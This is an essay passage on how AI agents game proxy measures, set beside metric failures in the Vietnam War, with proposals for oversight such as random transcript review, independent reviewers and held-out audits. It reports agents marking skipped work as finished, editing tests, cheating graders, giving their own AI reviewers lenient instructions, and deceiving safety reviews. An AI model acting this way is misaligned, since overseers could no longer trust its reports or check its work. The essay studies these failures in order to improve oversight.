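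The best recent support for his argument comes from people who use agents for hard work. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 post by Ryan Greenblatt, reports that AI systems were improving faster at making their work look good than at making it good, especially when the work was hard to check. Claude Opus 4.5 regularly skipped the trickier parts of large tasks and reported them as finished. Greenblatt guesses that training had rewarded the model for leaving out parts where it might visibly fail.

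This is close to what Christiano predicted, but Greenblatt deliberately gives agents unusually large and difficult tasks, and he expects ordinary programmers to see much less of the problem. He gave about a 70 percent chance that it would be greatly reduced within a year, at least on tasks like his. He thought it very likely to persist on tasks so hard to check that human experts often disagree about the answer.

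Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, a company that sells these models, was more positive about them. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), adapted from a document for colleagues, he wrote that most models of the time seemed pretty well aligned, though he was still very worried about later ones. His view may be consistent with Greenblatt's, since a model can be helpful and honest in most conversations and still oversell a week of unsupervised research.

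The first two steps of the argument have decent evidence behind them, but the fourth has much less. People are still patching proxies with some success, and in one set of tests the best models now cheat in under 1 percent of runs. But those tests cover only cheating that somebody knows how to detect, so a falling cheating rate is weak evidence about Christiano's argument, which concerns what happens when nobody knows how to detect it.

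Christiano has become more worried, and about a faster kind of failure. When he joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, he estimated the risk of an irreversible loss of control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three. Christiano (2026) explains in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that developers train agents to get as much reward as they can, and that recent incidents suggest the danger isn't just theoretical. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview from that November, Patel (2026) summarises Christiano's view that better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models. Christiano doesn't give any single current approach better than even odds of controlling AI far more capable than people.

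### Governing by inquiry

If every proxy eventually fails, regulators could plan for the failure, as *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) proposes for AI in general. The paper's "measurement trap" is Goodhart's law, but it argues that AI makes the problem worse. Benchmarks feed into the reward, so the model adapts without a human having to work out how to beat the test.

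This is somewhat overstated. A model usually doesn't change while someone is testing it, and developers try to keep the most important tests out of its training. But they don't always succeed. Gasser and colleagues note that OpenAI accidentally mixed several standard benchmarks into GPT-4's training data. They also cite a March 2026 NIST report which found that monitoring of AI systems after release was far less developed than testing before it.

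They propose three principles:

- Reviewers should regularly ask whether a measure still makes sense, as well as whether the number is good. If a platform's AI maximises user engagement, then engineers, outside researchers and affected users should meet to ask who is being harmed and what would count as failure.
- Evaluators should use several measures that constrain each other, and shouldn't combine them into one score. For hiring software, these might be accuracy, equal selection rates between groups, and stability when the applicants change.
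- When a measure stops working, evaluators should study why before replacing it. Each measure should also expire unless someone shows that it still tracks what it was meant to track.

Together, these would turn oversight "from control to inquiry", where the main question is whether anyone can still trust the instruments. In the invoice example, reviewers who asked which customers were losing money might well have found the 60 odd refunds, which no dashboard figure covered.

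The Vietnam cases suggest that the useful part of the proposal is working out beforehand how two figures should relate, so that a mismatch can be recognized as a sign of trouble. Having many measures didn't help MACV, which collected more than 180 and had no agreed way to choose between them. Comparing the body count with the number of weapons captured did expose Speedy Express, because dead fighters should have left weapons behind.

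Expiry dates could also make it easier to drop a metric because its results are bad. The command in Kabul dropped its district ratings after three years of decline, and a rule that metrics expire by default would have given it a respectable excuse. To prevent this, an outside body would have to decide which metrics lapse. Gasser and colleagues want independent reviews and several evaluators with different incentives, but they have no example of an institution that has run the whole scheme, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works.

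### Running the same task again

A manager of agents can run the same events again, which nobody in Vietnam could do. She can restore the company's software to its state before the invoice fix and give the task to 40 fresh agents, 20 of them with an added rule that they must report any test they want to change. This might take an afternoon. If 15 agents with the rule report the refund conflict and only four of the others do, she has good evidence that the rule works. Dell and Querubin were able to make as good a comparison for the bombing of hamlets only decades later, using surviving computer tapes and a rounding quirk.

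She can also undo the change. If the refund is wrong, an engineer can restore the old code and the company can write to its customers, whereas nobody could undo an air strike on a village. Undoing and rerunning both have limits, though. An agent might have sent emails, paid out money or deleted the only copy of something, and a rerun can't reproduce a website that has since changed.

Asking the agent also takes little effort. When Greenblatt asked agents whether they had completed the full instructions, they typically admitted immediately that they hadn't. AISI had less success when it asked models about breaking the rules of its cybersecurity tests, perhaps because models admit to unfinished work more readily than to cheating. A "no" is therefore very useful to a manager, but a "yes" is only weak evidence that the agent finished the work.

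These large advantages make the comparison with Vietnam seem rather unfair. With complete recordings of ambushes, MACV could have settled arguments over the body count much faster.

### Who has time to read it

Reading 1,000 transcripts a month at 20 minutes each would take 333 hours, or about two people working full time. If those people cost $60 an hour, each transcript costs $20 to read, while the agent fixed the invoices for $4. Few companies will pay five times the price of the work to check it. Most will read summaries instead, usually written by an AI system.

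Summaries can mislead other AI systems as well as people. Redwood Research's post describes write-ups that convinced AI reviewers the agent had achieved something when it hadn't. Occasionally this happened even when Greenblatt had told the reviewer to look for that exact kind of cheating. When the agent cheated and exaggerated, it got less done but the run looked better, so a manager who ranked runs by their reviews could easily pick the wrong ones.

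People who approve an agent's steps as it works also tend to stop paying attention. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, review research on this "approval fatigue". In one study they cite, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) describes a similar decline in doctors, engineers and lawyers who have to check AI output under tight quotas. They start looking for the expected surface features and try to clear the queue. The paper makes a philosophical argument and has no data on how often this happens, but the decline it describes seems plausible.

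Mitchell and colleagues think the problem gets worse with time, because people who rarely do the work lose the skill to judge it. The idea comes from Lisanne Bainbridge, who called it an irony of automation in 1983. The more a system can do by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. Their evidence comes from many fields, but the evidence on coding agents is still early. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which tired people approve bad work, developers train on those approvals, and later agents produce more bad work. This would resemble the loop in Vietnam, where low hamlet scores attracted bombing and the bombing lowered the scores further, but nobody has yet shown that it happens with agents.

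*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites a 2020 analysis by Athey and colleagues, which found that workers have less reason to gather information when an AI system usually decides. They pay less attention, and the organisation loses whatever they would have found out. An employer might therefore want people to keep making some decisions even where AI would decide better. The paper argues more broadly that AI will automate whatever people can measure, so how much they really gain from it will depend on the effort of human checking.

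### When a computer checks the proof

In mathematics, the measure can come very close to the goal. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and the stated assumptions, so confident writing can't hide a missing step. A checked proof covers every case the theorem is about, whereas the tests in the invoice example covered only 212 cases, and the agent could edit them.

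A person still has to check that the computer has the right theorem. Suppose a mathematician wants to know whether every network of a certain kind has some useful property, but mistakenly writes a definition that no network fits. The statement is then trivially true, because no network can be a counterexample. The checker will correctly accept a proof of it, but the mathematician will have learned nothing about networks. Reading one definition carefully is far easier than checking a 100-page proof, though, so the gap between the theorem proved and the theorem intended is much smaller than the gap between a body count and progress in a war.

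Even so, the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, wants more from papers than correct results. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem, the field, or why anyone cares. The organisers worry about talks by people who can't answer basic questions about their own work, and about the number of submissions, but they don't complain that such papers are wrong. STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. For 2027, the organisers limited each author to five papers and expected between 1,200 and 1,600 submissions, and STOC's public list has 1,665.

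Each submission also needs a 20 to 30 minute video in which an author explains the main ideas. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the author must be visible and must give the talk in person, though AI can help with the slides. STOC's *Call for Papers* adds that all listed authors must be human. Huiberts (2026) recalls in *The STOC Video* that the conference began asking authors for recorded talks in 2020 because of the pandemic. The organisers now ask for a video with every submission, as evidence that the authors understand it.

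The old measure failed without anyone gaming it. When people wrote their own proofs, a proof of a hard theorem was good evidence that its author understood the subject, so by choosing good papers the conference also got authors who understood them. With AI, someone can produce a proof without that understanding. A company that relies on agents may have the same problem. When an engineer fixed a bug, the company also gained someone who knew why the program worked, which it may not gain when an agent fixes the bug.

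The video is itself a proxy, because an author could rehearse a script that an AI system wrote, and nobody can interrupt with a question. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor, which seems unfair to people who prove good theorems but are nervous speakers. The organisers call the rules experiments and won't announce their decisions on papers until February 2027, so it is too early to know whether the videos help. A manager could improve on the idea by asking an engineer to explain, in person, why the refund should be $20.01, so that an engineer who didn't know would have to find out.

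### Reading raw records at random

A manager who reads 50 random transcripts out of 1,000 will probably learn if cheating is common, but she will miss most of the individual cases. Such a small sample is still very useful. Some of the best corrections in Vietnam came from small samples of original evidence. Enthoven's staff used 56 fights, and the gunship crews' rule for counting trucks as destroyed failed one test on real trucks. Connable's proposal to pass each unit's own account up the chain would have made such checks easier.

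The evidence on agents also suggests that when an agent cheats, someone who reads its record will often find signs of it. MIRI quotes Thaman's finding that in 72 percent of reward-hacking episodes, the model's written reasoning included an explicit rationale, often one that presented the exploit as legitimate. In the other 28 percent, a reader would have to notice the cheat from what the agent did. Readers should probably have a list of things to look for, such as edited tests and skipped instructions, since Greenblatt found that AI reviewers missed much more cheating when he hadn't told them to look for it. They should also read the record before the summary, so that the summary doesn't influence what they notice.

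Reading AI transcripts takes practice that few people have. A colleague says Bronson Schoen, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, has probably read more raw AI reasoning than anyone else alive. In *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, he discusses examples that include models reasoning about their graders and deceiving safety reviews. There seems to be no public trial of whether companies get better work when managers read transcripts, so the evidence for the practice is what readers have found.

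### Having someone else do the measuring

Independent measurement has worked well in the war cases. The hospital in Ben Tre had no stake in the 9th Division's kill ratio, and Ukraine's analysts in Kyiv don't receive any of the points they award.

For agents, there is direct evidence that it matters who appoints the reviewer. Greenblatt found that agents that launched their own AI reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that made their reviews much less critical. A manager should therefore write the reviewer's instructions herself. She should also give the reviewer a different question. In the invoice example, the second agent only confirmed that the tests passed, which the first agent had already arranged. If she had asked it to work out the correct refund from the company's policy, it could have caught the problem.

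Independent evaluators can still be wrong. The CIA had no ships or trucks of its own to defend, but it still underestimated the arms coming through Sihanoukville by two-thirds. Outside evaluators of AI have a similar difficulty. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks they have valuable work to do, but warns that no settled methods exist for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Developers publish results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on them.

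The person in charge also has to act on what the evaluator finds. Enthoven's analysts were independent of MACV and largely right about attrition, but the war went on much as before.

### Keeping the audit out of the reward

The remaining remedy is to have some numbers that nobody gains from improving. The best evidence for it in Vietnam is that advisers reported hamlet ratings, which hardly affected anyone's career, much more honestly than battalion commanders reported the body count, which did affect careers. The two jobs differed in many other ways, so career incentives may not explain the whole difference.

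Keeping an audit independent is hard with AI because a developer that leaves it out of the training reward can still use its results to decide which model to release. Greenblatt notes that companies naturally choose the training methods that produce the best-looking behaviour. He suspects that Anthropic fitted its work too closely to its own metrics, which might partly explain why its models seemed worse to him than its published assessments suggested.

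Chance alone can make a model's reported cheating rate too low. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model, all of which cheat in exactly 5 percent of tasks. It reads 100 transcripts from each and releases the version with the fewest cheats, which will show about two on average. The developer then reports a cheating rate of about 2 percent for a model that cheats 5 percent of the time, though nobody has lied and no model has learned to hide its cheating. The gap would be wider if the versions could also learn to fool the person reading the transcripts.

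To correct for having chosen a lucky version, the developer can read another 100 transcripts that played no part in the choice and report only that result, which will average five cheats. A manager comparing agents from several companies can do the same, but she would have to read twice as many transcripts, and she was already short of time for the first 50. She can also act on every cheat she finds, by restoring the test and correcting the refunds, as long as she doesn't rank the agents by the number of cheats found and then quote that same number as proof of their honesty.
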